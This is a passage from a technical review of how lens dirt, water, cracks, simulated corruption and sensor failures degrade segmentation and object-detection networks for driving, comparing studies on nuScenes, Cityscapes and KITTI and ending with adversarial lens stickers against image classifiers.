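where x is the clean image, c(x) is a corrupted copy of it and M is 1 where the damage applies and 0 elsewhere. This is the occlusion equation with a hard-edged mask and with the corrupted copy in place of the obstruction. To make M, the researchers divided the image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels and corrupted each square with probability r, choosing new squares for every image. Their main results use r = 0.5 and three kinds of corruption: a change in brightness, artificial snow and Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel.

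They report accuracy separately for pixels inside and outside the corrupted squares. They also calculate a relative corruption error, which is the accuracy lost in a region divided by the clean accuracy there. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a relative error of 0.25.

The figures below are for five of the networks at the highest severity in the results. Each pair gives the percent accuracy inside and then outside the corrupted squares.

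| Network | Clean image | Brightness | Snow | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 (transformer) | 80.9 | 66.0 / 78.6 | 21.1 / 74.5 | 42.2 / 77.7 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 80.6 | 64.8 / 73.0 | 22.3 / 66.1 | 16.3 / 58.1 |
| BiSeNet-R101 | 82.3 | 53.7 / 74.1 | 19.8 / 68.2 | 22.4 / 70.7 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 49.1 / 71.6 | 11.6 / 60.4 | 15.6 / 59.8 |
| PIDNet-S | 80.0 | 48.8 / 69.0 | 18.2 / 61.2 | 12.2 / 52.8 |

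The second figure in each pair matters most for context because it covers unaltered pixels, where any loss of accuracy is due to damage elsewhere in the image. With noise, PIDNet-S lost 27 points outside the corrupted squares. SegFormer-B1 and DeepLabV3-ResNet are almost equally accurate on clean images, but with noise SegFormer-B1 lost 3 points outside the squares and DeepLabV3-ResNet lost more than 22, for relative errors of about 0.04 and 0.28.

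Inside the squares, SegFormer's advantage is much less consistent. It is large for noise, but DeepLabV3-ResNet is slightly ahead for snow at this severity. A network can evidently limit the errors that spread outside the squares without segmenting well inside them.

#### Does the error fade with distance?

The benchmark doesn't settle this, because Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues sort pixels into inside and outside the damage without measuring how far the outside ones are from it. At r = 0.5, most outside pixels would be close to damage anyway. A clean square away from the image border shares edges with four others, and the chance that all four are clean is only 1 in 16.

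Two of their other tests provide indirect evidence. When they varied r, the convolutional DeepLab networks roughly matched SegFormer under snow, both inside and outside the squares, as long as the damaged share was small. As the share grew, their errors rose faster than SegFormer's. Under noise, SegFormer was well ahead even with little damage. For a small smear, the choice of network may therefore matter less than the table suggests, depending on how the smear changes the image.

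They also moved a patch of designed noise from the centre of the image to the bottom-left corner. The relative error outside the patch differed between the two positions by about 0.06 for PSPNet and 0.05 for BiSeNet-R101. SegFormer was less sensitive to the patch's position. This is roughly what one would expect, since a convolution's effect spreads outwards from the patch and is cut off by the image border, whereas attention has no built-in limit on distance. However, the difference is modest and was measured only with a designed pattern. A proper test would group the visible pixels by their distance from a single mark and compare each group's errors with those on the clean image.

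#### Transformers, convolutions and designed noise

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues believe SegFormer contained the damage so well because global attention lets it draw on the clean parts of the image. This matches the case in the attention example where the mark scores −5, but they didn't test it, for instance by removing the attention from SegFormer. The only transformers they tested were two versions of SegFormer, so something else about its design could also be responsible.

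The results show that a wider receptive field does not always mean more damage. Under snow, SegFormer-B1 lost about 6 points outside the corrupted squares, while PSPNet, which has its own context modules, lost 21. The receptive field limits how far an effect can spread, but whether it spreads depends on how the network processes the corrupted features.

The ranking reversed when the researchers designed the damage to mislead the network. They altered a patch of 100 × 100 pixels at the centre of the image, changing no brightness value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The transformer's accuracy outside the patch fell from 0.73 to 0.25, and to 0.17 when the limit was 32. DeepLabV3-ResNet lost much less accuracy. The same long reach probably explains the transformer's larger loss, because a pattern that attracts a high attention score can affect every position at once.

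These figures describe a worst case that no single image produced. The researchers ran a series of attacks, aiming each new one at the pixels that were still right, and counted a pixel as wrong if any attack had changed it. For a larger patch, this raised SegFormer's relative error from about 0.6 with one attack to about 0.95 with five. The 0.95 is the share of correct labels that some pattern in that spot could overturn. It is useful for judging safety margins, but an attacker with one pattern gets the smaller effect of about 0.6.

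#### Mixing the two kinds of network

Since the two kinds of network have opposite weaknesses, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried averaging them. For each pixel they combined the class scores of a convolutional network f₁ and a SegFormer f₂:

g = γf₁ + (1 − γ)f₂

At γ = 0.4, the mixture kept most of f₁'s resistance to designed noise, even though the attacks targeted the mixture directly. It also substantially reduced the error under ordinary noise. The effect was clearest when DeepLab was the convolutional network in the mixture. With a well-chosen γ, accuracy on clean images didn't fall and sometimes rose slightly.

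The effect of raising γ is less clear. In the formula, a larger γ gives more weight to the convolutional network, which should make the mixture weaker against ordinary noise, but the paper describes the opposite trend. The result therefore supports an intermediate mixture, but the network's weight may not be the 0.4 that the formula implies.

The ordinary-noise score for the mixtures covers only pixels inside the corrupted squares, and the designed-noise score covers only pixels outside the patch. Neither shows whether mixing reduces the errors that ordinary damage causes in the clean part of the image. This is a bigger gap for anyone interested in lenses, because a smear on the lens causes this kind of error.

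#### Would a dirty lens do the same?

The benchmark shows that damage in one part of an image can cause many errors in another. The same should happen when a lens is obstructed, because the networks and the mechanisms are the same, but the size of the effect is harder to predict. Snow, brightness changes and noise all leave some of the scene visible, so the "inside" scores measure how well a network recognizes a damaged scene more than how well it guesses what is behind an opaque mark. Unlike most mud, the squares have hard edges, change position from image to image and cover half the view. Mud also tends to blur fine detail, whereas noise adds some, so a network that copes well with noise might handle mud no better than other networks do.

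### Taking the cars out of street scenes

The benchmark changes an image's appearance but leaves most of its contents in place. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, instead removed one object from a photograph, filled the gap with plausible background, and checked whether the labels on everything else changed. If the filling worked, it left no strange texture to affect the network's output, so a change in the other labels showed how much they had depended on the missing object.

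They used UPerNet, a convolutional segmentation network, and ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with 140 labelled classes. For each image, they cut out an object along its known outline, with a small margin, and used a second network to fill the gap with background. They excluded large background classes such as road and sky, and any object covering 30% or more of the image, because the filled-in result would have been poor. For each pair of classes, they measured the share of images in which removing one class changed the IoU of the other by more than a set threshold.

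Removing a car affected the IoU of road in 21% of cases and of sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the scene as sidewalk after the car was removed, though there was no sidewalk there. In others, removing a street sign worsened the labels on road and sidewalk, and removing trees worsened the labels on grass. Some of the changes were far from the removed object, so a small missing region could cause large errors in a distant part of the image.

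Not all of these changes are errors. Removing a plant affected the label on its pot in half of cases, often changing it to "trash can", which a pot without a plant somewhat resembles. The 21% figure also includes cases where the IoU went up, so it isn't the share of images in which road labels got worse.

Shetty and colleagues argue that the painted patches themselves did not confuse the network, because most removals had little effect on most classes. Strong effects were confined to particular pairs, such as car and road. Poor painting would presumably have caused errors across classes.

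Further evidence comes from unedited photographs. The table gives IoU on street images with and without cars, for the ordinary network and for one trained on a mixture of normal images and images with objects removed.

| Network | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UPerNet | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

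The gap between the 258 photographs with cars and the 149 without is large, but the ones without may have been harder to segment, since a country lane has a less distinct edge than a city street. The second row gives results for another network on the same photographs. Training with objects removed recovered 0.04 of the 0.18 gap for road and 0.06 of the 0.27 gap for sidewalk. At least that much of the gap seems to come from a reliance on cars that training can reduce. The rest could come from either that reliance or the difficulty of the photographs.

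After this training, removing another object affected road in at most 9% of cases and sidewalk in at most 14%. When the researchers chose which objects to remove at random, overall mIoU fell from 0.377 to 0.320, because they often removed large objects, which left badly painted holes. When they favoured classes that the network already segmented well, and also penalised it for still predicting the missing object, mIoU rose slightly to 0.385.

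In a smaller experiment with only three classes (car, road and sidewalk), Shetty and colleagues trained UPerNet on images that contained at least two of the classes, then tested it on images that contained just one. It scored 0.52, compared with 0.67 for a network trained on both kinds of image. Training on edited versions of the same smaller set raised the score to 0.65, so the shortage of training images can't explain the whole drop. The network had learned to recognise each class partly from the presence of the others.

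The same effect is starker in networks that only identify which objects a photograph contains. In one example, a keyboard detector scored a desk with monitors but no keyboard at 4.67, and the same desk with the keyboard but no monitors at 1.99. The mouse detector made this kind of mistake in more than 90% of cases, despite a very good ordinary test score. Standard tests reveal little of this problem because their images contain the same combinations of objects as the training set.

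The network's dependence on context is the finding that applies best to lens damage. If UPerNet uses cars to tell road from sidewalk, mud that hides the cars removes that cue just as editing them out does. The percentages apply less well, and it isn't clear whether they would rise or fall. Mud rarely covers exactly one object, and it adds an unfamiliar shape to the image, which could cause further errors like those found in the 14-network benchmark. But mud might also mislead a network less, because a brown haze doesn't indicate that the street is empty, as a convincingly edited image does.

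### A quarter of an ultrasound image

In *DAUNet*, Munir, Jabbar and Khan (2025) simply deleted a region, which neither of these studies does. Their network outlines a baby's head and the mother's pubic bone in ultrasound images taken during labour. To test its robustness, they removed one quadrant of the image at a time and compared the results with those of UNet, the older network on which theirs is based.

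DAUNet differs from UNet partly in using deformable convolution. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter always reads the same nine positions around a pixel. In the deformable version, the output at position p is

Y(p) = Σ K(k)·F(p + k + Δp_k)

where F holds the input features, k runs over the nine places in the filter, K(k) is the weight for each place, and Δp_k is a shift that the network calculates from the image. With all shifts at zero this is an ordinary convolution. Next to a blank quadrant, an ordinary filter would read three of its nine values from the blank area. A deformable one could in principle shift those three readings back to where there is something to see.

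In the pictures Munir and colleagues present, DAUNet's shifts changed depending on which quadrant was missing, and its outlines stayed smooth and close to the true ones, while UNet's outlines broke into fragments or became distorted, particularly around the head. This is the clearest example in these studies of boundaries moving when part of an image disappears.

The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of example images with no accuracy figures for the masked inputs. We can't tell how much better DAUNet did or how typical the examples are. UNet's outlines were also less accurate on complete images, so some of the visible difference may have existed before the masking. For head and bone together, UNet scored 90.6 on the Dice measure against DAUNet's 92.0, and a standard measure of boundary error was 17.0 for UNet and 12.8 for DAUNet. Since DAUNet adds both an attention step and deformable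 convolution, the masking test also can't show which of them helped.

The test also combines errors from the hidden and visible regions. The network has to infer any outline in the blank quadrant without image data from that area, whereas outline errors elsewhere come from lost context. The two regions could easily have been scored separately, because the position of the missing quadrant was known.

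A blank quadrant, like a painted black rectangle, is a crude stand-in for dirt, but the subject matter is a larger obstacle to applying the result to cars. Every test image shows the same two structures in roughly the same arrangement, and a baby's head is a smooth oval, so three quarters of the outline largely determine the rest. On a street, the visible three quarters of the image may similarly determine the line of the kerb, but they provide very little evidence of whether a child is standing in the missing quarter.

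## How much accuracy do dirt, cracks and blocked cameras cost, and how much do other sensors give back?

Another sensor can supply information missing from a partly blocked image. If mud hides a child from a car's camera, a laser scanner on the roof may still detect the child. How much this helps depends on how much the mud reduces accuracy, which researchers have measured mainly on two tasks.

The two tasks are segmentation, which is scored by IoU, and object detection, in which a network draws a box around each car or pedestrian and gives it a confidence score. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that get a correct box. If a street has ten cars and a detector draws ten boxes, eight of them correct, precision and recall are both 0.8. Mud that hides a car lowers recall, and a crack that the network mistakes for a car lowers precision.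 Accepting only the most confident boxes usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean AP over classes.

### Drawing damage onto clean driving images

Much of the evidence comes from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives through Boston and Singapore. The recording car carried six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar et al., October 2025) adds four kinds of damage to the camera images and keeps the original labels, so any change in a network's score comes from the damage.

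For dirt, the software divides each image into a 10 × 10 grid and places patches at random within each cell, making them stronger where the picture is bright. It then adds three layers of patches, M₀ to M₂, to the clean image x:

x' = x + α(M₀ + M₁ + M₂), clipped to the range 0–255

The opacity α ranges from 0.1 for light dirt to 0.3 for heavy dirt, and the density of patches varies too. The formula shifts a pixel's brightness, whereas the occlusion equation reduces the scene's share of the light. A dark patch that subtracts 30 from a wall of brightness 200 and a tyre of brightness 40 leaves 170 and 10, so the difference between them is still 160. The shift destroys information only when it would push a pixel past the end of the brightness scale. Kumar and colleagues report that their dirt completely masked the pixels under it, so the shifts must often be that large, but the formula is a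 poor model of a thin film.

To simulate water, the software blurs the whole image in one direction and then blends in a layer of droplets, with α again at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. This is the occlusion equation applied to a blurred scene, and at least 70% of each pixel's value still comes from that scene. Because the blur affects every pixel, there is no clear-view region to score separately.

Scratches come from publicly available textures that vary in severity and transparency. The fourth kind of damage uses masks from WoodScape, a set of images from soiled car cameras. The software blurs the picture inside each mask with a filter 15, 51, 101 or 251 pixels wide and adds nothing opaque, so the result resembles mist on the glass whatever the original dirt looked like.

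The researchers measured how much each effect changes a picture by comparing clean and damaged images using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that equals 1 for identical images.

| Damage | Setting | Mean drop in SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.43, 0.73, 0.88 |
| Water blur | α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.45 |
| Scratches | Mixed severities | 0.34 |
| WoodScape soiling | Mixed filter widths | 0.07 |

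They also ran three networks on damaged data. Vehicle segmentation fell from an IoU of 47.4% to 34.3%, segmentation of the road layout from an mIoU of 70.9% to 60.1%, and object detection from an mAP of 56.6% to 48.6%. They don't specify in the results which kind of damage, at which setting, produced each figure, but the vehicle result is identical to one from an earlier study by the same group that used WoodScape soiling. That soiling barely changed SSIM, yet it seems to have lowered the vehicle network's score by more than a quarter. An image's overall similarity to the original is evidently a weak guide to how well a network will perform on it. The comparison is inexact, because the earlier study used only the widest filter, while the SSIM figure averages over all four.

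### Vehicles seen from above

Kumar, Truong and colleagues ran that earlier study, *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025), on Simple-BEV. This network merges six camera views into a bird's-eye view (BEV) map of the ground around the car and marks the cells that contain vehicles.

A camera doesn't measure distance, so Simple-BEV has to work out which image features belong to which map cell. Radar and LiDAR returns already have a position in space, so they go onto the map directly. For LiDAR, each small block of space gets a 1 if at least one laser return came from it and a 0 otherwise. A second network then processes the combined map.

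The tests used three kinds of simulated damage: a square box at a random place in each image, blocked regions where neighbouring cameras overlap, and WoodScape soiling with the 251-pixel filter. The figures are IoU in percent.

| Damage to the cameras | Cameras only | With radar | With LiDAR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| Random boxes | 40.6 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
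| Overlap regions | 45.3 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 62.8 |
| Soiling patterns | 34.3 | 43.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 |

With soiled cameras, adding both sensors raises IoU from 34.3 to 54.5, which is higher than the camera-only network scored with clean lenses. The same sensors add 17.1 points when the cameras are clean, so only about 3 points of the 20.2-point gain are specific to the occlusion.

Soiling lowers the camera-only network's score by 13.1 points, or 27.6%, and the score with the full set of sensors by 10.0 points, or 15.5%. The percentage loss is nearly halved with the full set, but part of that reduction comes from dividing by a higher clean score.

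Extra sensors didn't always reduce the loss. With random boxes, the network with all three kinds of sensor lost 6.2 points, only slightly less than the 6.8 lost with cameras alone. With the overlap regions blocked, the camera-LiDAR network lost 4.6 points, more than twice the camera-only loss of 2.1. Kumar and colleagues don't explain the larger loss, which may be a quirk of how that network learned to combine its inputs.

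Radar and LiDAR can measure the region that mud hides from the camera, provided they have a clear view of it. With cameras alone, the network can only infer from context whether a vehicle is there. In the study's example pictures, vehicles vanish from the map under the soiled areas and reappear when the other sensors are added. We can't tell from the single IoU how much of the remaining 10-point loss lies in those areas.

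### Why a fused detector hardly notices dirty cameras

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues moved from segmentation to detection in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (November 2025). BEVFusion also builds a top-down map, but it estimates distance explicitly. For each pixel, the network assigns a probability to each of a set of distances, then spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in those proportions. If it assigns a probability of one third each to 20, 30 and 40 metres, the features of one car are spread over 20 metres of the map. LiDAR measures distance directly, so its returns don't have this uncertainty. The network stacks the camera and LiDAR maps, and convolutional layers turn the stack into 3D boxes.

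One study tested versions of BEVFusion trained on clean data and changed only the test inputs. It blurred the camera images inside WoodScape masks and called this moderate occlusion. To degrade the LiDAR, it deleted points at random, 90% of them in the main test.

| Sensors in use | Damage | mAP, clean | mAP, damaged | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Soiling patterns | 35.6 | 20.9 | 41.3% |
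| LiDAR | 90% of points removed | 64.7 | 34.1 | 47.3% |
| Both | Cameras soiled | 68.5 | 65.7 | 4.1% |
| Both | 90% of LiDAR points removed | 68.5 | 50.1 | 26.8% |

The fall from 68.5 to 65.7 looks like impressive resilience. The second row explains most of it. LiDAR alone already reaches 64.7, so clean cameras contribute only 3.8 points to the fused score, and there is little for the dirt to take away. Soiling removes 2.8 of those 3.8 points, or about three quarters of the cameras' contribution. In that sense the dirt hurts the camera branch badly, and the fused network loses little because it was hardly using the cameras for this task. (The subtraction is approximate, since a network trained on LiDAR alone isn't quite the fused network minus its cameras.)

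Detection in nuScenes favours LiDAR, because a box counts as correct only if its centre is close to the object's true position on the ground. A camera-based detector may recognise a bus ahead and still misplace it by several metres. The benchmark also has no task that depends on colour alone, such as reading a traffic light, where LiDAR would be a poor substitute for a blocked camera.

When the LiDAR degrades, the cameras matter far more:

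| LiDAR points removed | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, LiDAR and clean cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.68 | 68.52 | 3.84 |
| 30% | 62.58 | 67.26 | 4.68 |
| 60% | 56.94 | 63.95 | 7.01 |
| 70% | 54.65 | 62.90 | 8.25 |
| 80% | 48.06 | 59.08 | 11.02 |
| 90% | 34.09 | 50.09 | 16.00 |

The two sensors compensate for each other, though unequally. In one example, the fused network detected an object immediately, while the thinned LiDAR alone detected it five frames later, when it was nearer. At two frames a second, that is a delay of 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres.

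Kumar and colleagues conclude that the fused model relies more on LiDAR than on its cameras. This is probably right, but the 4.1% and 26.8% losses don't establish it, because removing 90% of the LiDAR points is much more severe than a moderate blur. Removing 30% of the LiDAR points lowered the fused model's mAP by only 1.3 points, less than soiling the cameras did. The clean scores of 64.7 for LiDAR and 35.6 for cameras are better evidence for the conclusion.

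Random thinning is also an optimistic model of mud on a LiDAR's window, because it leaves some returns from every direction, whereas a lump of mud would remove nearly all the returns from one sector. *Occluded nuScenes* includes scripts to simulate such blind sectors, but Kumar and colleagues describe tests of them as work in progress. They degraded one type of sensor at a time, so their results don't cover a splash that hits the cameras and the LiDAR together. However, they soiled all six cameras, which is harsher than an egg hitting one.

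### When the LiDAR goes dark

A fused network can do worse than a camera-only one when its LiDAR fails. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, trained two versions of BEVFusion and a related detector, then tested them with sensors missing. The BEVFusion versions lost accuracy only mildly when cameras dropped out. When the LiDAR failed completely, the ordinary detectors' mAP fell to 0.0, even though all the cameras still worked.

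The stacked map is the likely reason. The layers that process it were trained on examples in which LiDAR features were always present and usually the most informative part. When the LiDAR map is empty, those layers receive input unlike anything in training, and they can't use the camera features that remain. In Kumar and colleagues' test, a tenth of the LiDAR points was enough to hold mAP at 50.1. The two teams' networks and set-ups differ, but the contrast suggests that a fused detector can keep working with sparse LiDAR returns but can fail without any.

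The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Grace-BEV, keeps two routes from the images to the map. Route A uses LiDAR to place image features, and route B manages without it. The network mixes them as

F = αF_A + (1 − α)F_B

where it calculates α, between 0 and 1, from the average and maximum values in the LiDAR features. A further step reweights the mixed image features and the LiDAR features, cell by cell, before the detector reads them. The network also trains on examples with a sensor missing. With the LiDAR gone, this raised mAP from 0.0 to as much as 34.7, close to the 35.6 that camera-only BEVFusion scored in the other study. On clean data, mAP rose by up to 1.4 points.

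That result matters more than the 4.1% loss for anyone relying on a second sensor as backup. The backup protects against a blocked camera only if the network can work with either sensor alone, and ordinary training on complete data doesn't ensure that.

### Water on real glass

The studies described so far used digital damage. Real damage is harder to study because a fair comparison needs the same scene with and without it, and traffic keeps moving. Two teams avoided this problem by photographing images on a monitor.

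In *Rainy screens*, Porav, Musat and colleagues (2020) displayed Cityscapes images on a screen and photographed them through a tilted pane of glass, first dry and then wet from spray nozzles. They ran DeepLab v3+, a convolutional segmentation network trained on the original dataset, on all three sets of images. Its mIoU was 0.79 on the original files, 0.71 on the photographs through dry glass and 0.18 on those through wet glass. Rephotographing the screen caused the first drop, so the water accounts for the fall from 0.71 to 0.18, a 75% drop.

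That loss is much bigger than in the simulated segmentation tests, and the set-up may have contributed. The pane was about 15 cm from the lens and the monitor 32 cm, so when the camera focused on the screen, the drops were not far out of focus. The same camera focused on a distant street would have blurred them nearly twice as much. Sharper drops distort the picture more strongly but over a smaller area, so it is unclear whether this raised or lowered the score.

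In *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces* (2025), Kim, Yang and colleagues used a pipette to put single drops of 1 to 10 microlitres on a camera's cover glass, and ran the detector YOLOv8 on pictures of people standing 5 to 50 metres away. Through clean glass, mean average precision (mAP) was 0.99 for the largest figures and 0.74 for the smallest. Heavy contamination reduced the score for the smallest to 0.12.

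The glass's surface mattered as well as the amount of water. A drop spreads out on bare glass, with a contact angle of 66°, but beads up at 112.5° on a water-repellent coating and covers less of the view. On bare glass, drops larger than 3 microlitres cut mAP to zero, partly because Kim and colleagues put the drop in the centre of the glass.

Kim and colleagues also sprayed the glass with water and tested four detectors on 600 road and surveillance images. At the heaviest setting, water covered 55% of the bare glass and 44% of the coated glass. Every detector, including one built on a transformer, lost accuracy, and lost more through the bare glass. Across the experiments, losses reached 90% on bare glass and stayed below 60% with the coating. At least for water, a coating can therefore prevent some of the damage that software would otherwise have to repair. The experiments didn't include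 mud or dust.

### Cracked glass

Cracks are even harder to test, because each one ruins a piece of glass and no two are alike. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari therefore simulated them in *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (AAAI 2026).

Their program scatters 10,000 points over a virtual pane and joins neighbouring points into a mesh of triangles. It then strikes the pane at a random point and in a random direction. The glass breaks where the stress exceeds its critical strength divided by a safety factor. From the point of impact, the stress passed to a neighbouring point is

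σ_neighbour = σ·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction of the blow and the line to that neighbour. A point straight ahead receives the full stress, and a point 60° to one side receives half. The crack follows the edges with the most stress until the stress drops below a threshold, and the program links the stressed points by the shortest set of connections that joins them all. For the final picture, it treats each piece of crack as a tiny mirror, works out how much light the mirror reflects, and blurs the result, because glass that close to a lens is out of focus. The whole process takes a second or two per image, compared with about 20 hours for an earlier high-resolution simulator.

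Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2024) also ran two tests with real glass, which the supplement to *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* describes in more detail. Indoors, they broke sheets of tempered glass with a small hammer and clamped them between a camera and a vehicle. Even light scratches showed up in the photographs, and a heavily fractured sheet could blur almost the entire picture. Outdoors, they put a small camera behind a coin-sized crack in a windscreen and ran YOLOv8 on the video. YOLOv8 missed a passing vehicle in most frames and reported a nonexistent object in almost every frame. It detected a pedestrian only occasionally, and sometimes labelled the person as a surfboard. These tests show that a real crack can cause both misses and false alarms, but they are a handful of examples with no overall accuracy figure.

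The accuracy figures come from cracks added digitally to existing datasets. One set of cracks comes from 65 photographs of real cracked glass, expanded to 10,000 by shifting, flipping and cropping, and the other contains 10,000 simulated cracks. The team scored only objects that lay within the crack pattern. The figures below are AP in percent. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

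| Dataset and detector | Class | Clean | Photographed cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Truck | 12.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Car | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.5 | 54.3 | 26.0 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Truck | 62.0 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Car | 80.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 |

Most scores fall, some by a lot. The exception is the first row, where cracked glass appears to make YOLOv8 nearly three times as good at finding pedestrians. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that a crack can add a clear edge, and point to a car in the windscreen video whose detection confidence rose from 0.75 to 0.92.

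A change this large more likely comes from which pedestrians the test counted, though edges could explain an occasional case. If the clean score covers every pedestrian and the cracked score only those under a crack, the second group may have been easier to detect. The 2024 version gives this explanation some support. With its third set of cracks, generated by a neural network, truck AP rises from 12.4 to 33.33 and is exactly 33.33 at all three overlap thresholds tested, which suggests that the sample contained very few trucks.

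On a third dataset, MS-COCO, Faster R-CNN's AP for people was 0.035% on clean images, too low for a further drop to be meaningful.

The simulated cracks look statistically similar to the photographed ones. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, they are 0.36 apart, compared with 2.43 for street scenes and pictures of cats. But on BDD100K, photographed cracks lowered pedestrian AP by 12 points, while simulated ones lowered it by 41. The simulator is therefore useful for showing that a detector is fragile, but much less useful for predicting how much accuracy a particular stone chip will take away.

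### Why the losses can't be ranked

Set side by side, the results seem to invite a ranking:

| Test | Task | Real or simulated damage | Score, clean → damaged | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed cracks, BDD100K pedestrians (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Detection | Real cracks, added digitally | AP 66.5 → 54.3 | 18% |
| Soiling patterns, Simple-BEV (Kumar and colleagues, January 2025) | Segmentation | Simulated | IoU 47.4 → 34.3 | 28% |
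| Soiling patterns, camera-only BEVFusion (Kumar and colleagues, November 2025) | Detection | Simulated | mAP 35.6 → 20.9 | 41% |
| Simulated cracks, BDD100K pedestrians (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Detection | Simulated | AP 66.5 → 26.0 | 61% |
| Sprayed glass, Cityscapes (Porav and colleagues) | Segmentation | Real water, scenes on a monitor | mIoU 71 → 18 | 75% |
| Water drops, smallest people (Kim and colleagues) | Detection | Real water, scenes on a monitor | mAP 74 → 12 | 84% |

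Severity alone can produce almost any figure in the last column, so the table doesn't show that water is worse than cracks or that detection suffers more than segmentation. In *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*, Baris, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well networks found vehicles in obstructed and compressed video. *Occluded nuScenes* adapts their code for its dirt and water. Accuracy fell by 7% to 90%, depending on the conditions. Compressing clean video by as much as 70 to 1 did little harm, so the accuracy lost to an obstruction can also depend on how the image is processed afterwards.

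The same mistake also affects the scores differently. Suppose mud hides one side of a car, and the overlap between the network's box and the true box falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The detection still counts at a threshold of 0.5, so the score doesn't drop, but at 0.75 the car becomes a miss. A segmentation network whose overlap fell by the same amount would lose a third of its IoU.

Tests also differ in what they leave out. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude everything outside the crack, so their figures omit any errors that spread into the clear part of the view. In the metalens experiment described earlier, Yoon and colleagues found that dirt left holes and spurious regions in the labels, but they dropped any class with an IoU of zero before averaging. This can hide the worst failures, where the network no longer finds a class anywhere. If three classes score 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the mIoU is 0.47 with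 the third class and 0.70 without it.

Results for the same model name on the same dataset may not be comparable. In the November 2025 study, BEVFusion's clean mAP on nuScenes is 35.6 with cameras alone, 64.7 with LiDAR alone and 68.5 with both. *Occluded nuScenes* reports a clean mAP of 56.6 for BEVFusion, which matches none of these, and doesn't specify the sensors. The 14% loss it reports under dirt could therefore be a good result for a camera-only model or a poor one for a model that also uses LiDAR.

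## How much worse is a lens mark designed to mislead the network?

In most of those tests, the dirt, water and cracks landed at random or where a simulator put them. An attacker who has a copy of the network can instead search for the mark that causes the most useful error. Unlike opaque paint, which only removes information, a designed mark can leave almost the whole scene visible and add something, such as a faint tint or streak, that pushes the network's scores towards a chosen wrong answer.

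In the clearest comparison so far, a designed mark made a detector miss about twice as many stop signs as a random mark did, but plain coloured film made it miss even more.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

In general terms, the attacker looks for the mark θ that solves

max over θ in Θ of the average over x of R(f(A_θ(x)))

Here x runs over clean images that the camera might take, A_θ(x) is the same image taken through the mark, and f is the network. R rises as the output gets closer to the error the attacker wants, such as a wrong label, a wrong distance or false confidence. For a translucent mark, A_θ is the occlusion equation, and θ determines m and o. The formula averages over images because the mark can't change from frame to frame. Θ is the set of marks that someone could put on the lens.

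A digital attacker can adjust every pixel separately, so Θ is huge. It is much smaller for a mark on a lens, because blur rules out fine detail, a printer can't reproduce every colour, and a slightly misplaced mark affects the wrong pixels.

A toy example shows how much blur matters. Suppose brightening any one of 100 pixels by one unit moves the score of the wrong class by +1 or −1, with equal probability. Brightening or darkening the pixels at random moves the score by about 8 in one direction or the other, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows all the signs can make every change count and move it by 100. Now suppose blur forces each block of 25 pixels to change together. Most of the effects within a block cancel out, leaving about 4, so the best the attacker can do with four blocks is about 16. That is still twice the random result, but a small fraction of what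 a digital attacker could achieve. (Real networks are not this simple, and their sensitivities are not random.)

### Stickers on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter were the first to carry out such an attack with a real camera (*Adversarial camera stickers*, 2019). They attacked ResNet-50, a network that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, and had full access to it. They designed a mostly transparent sticker with a few soft dots, then filmed objects through it from different angles and distances. Each row below covers 1,000 video frames.

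| Object filmed | Label the attackers wanted | Correct | Wanted label | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 19% | 61% | 20% |
| Street sign | Envelope | 22% | 53% | 25% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 33% | 43% | 24% |

The wanted label appeared in about 53% of frames on average. Li and colleagues give no results for the same videos without a sticker or with random dots, so the low share of correct labels could partly reflect awkward camera angles. The wrong labels are better evidence. Random errors among 1,000 classes would very rarely turn a street sign into a guitar pick, let alone in 61% of frames. (Labelling a keyboard "space bar" is less impressive, since a keyboard has one.)

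In a simulated version on test photographs, the share of keyboards labelled correctly fell from 85% to 48%, and the share labelled "mouse" rose from 0% to 36%. The filmed result may be higher because each video shows one object, so 1,000 frames amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials.

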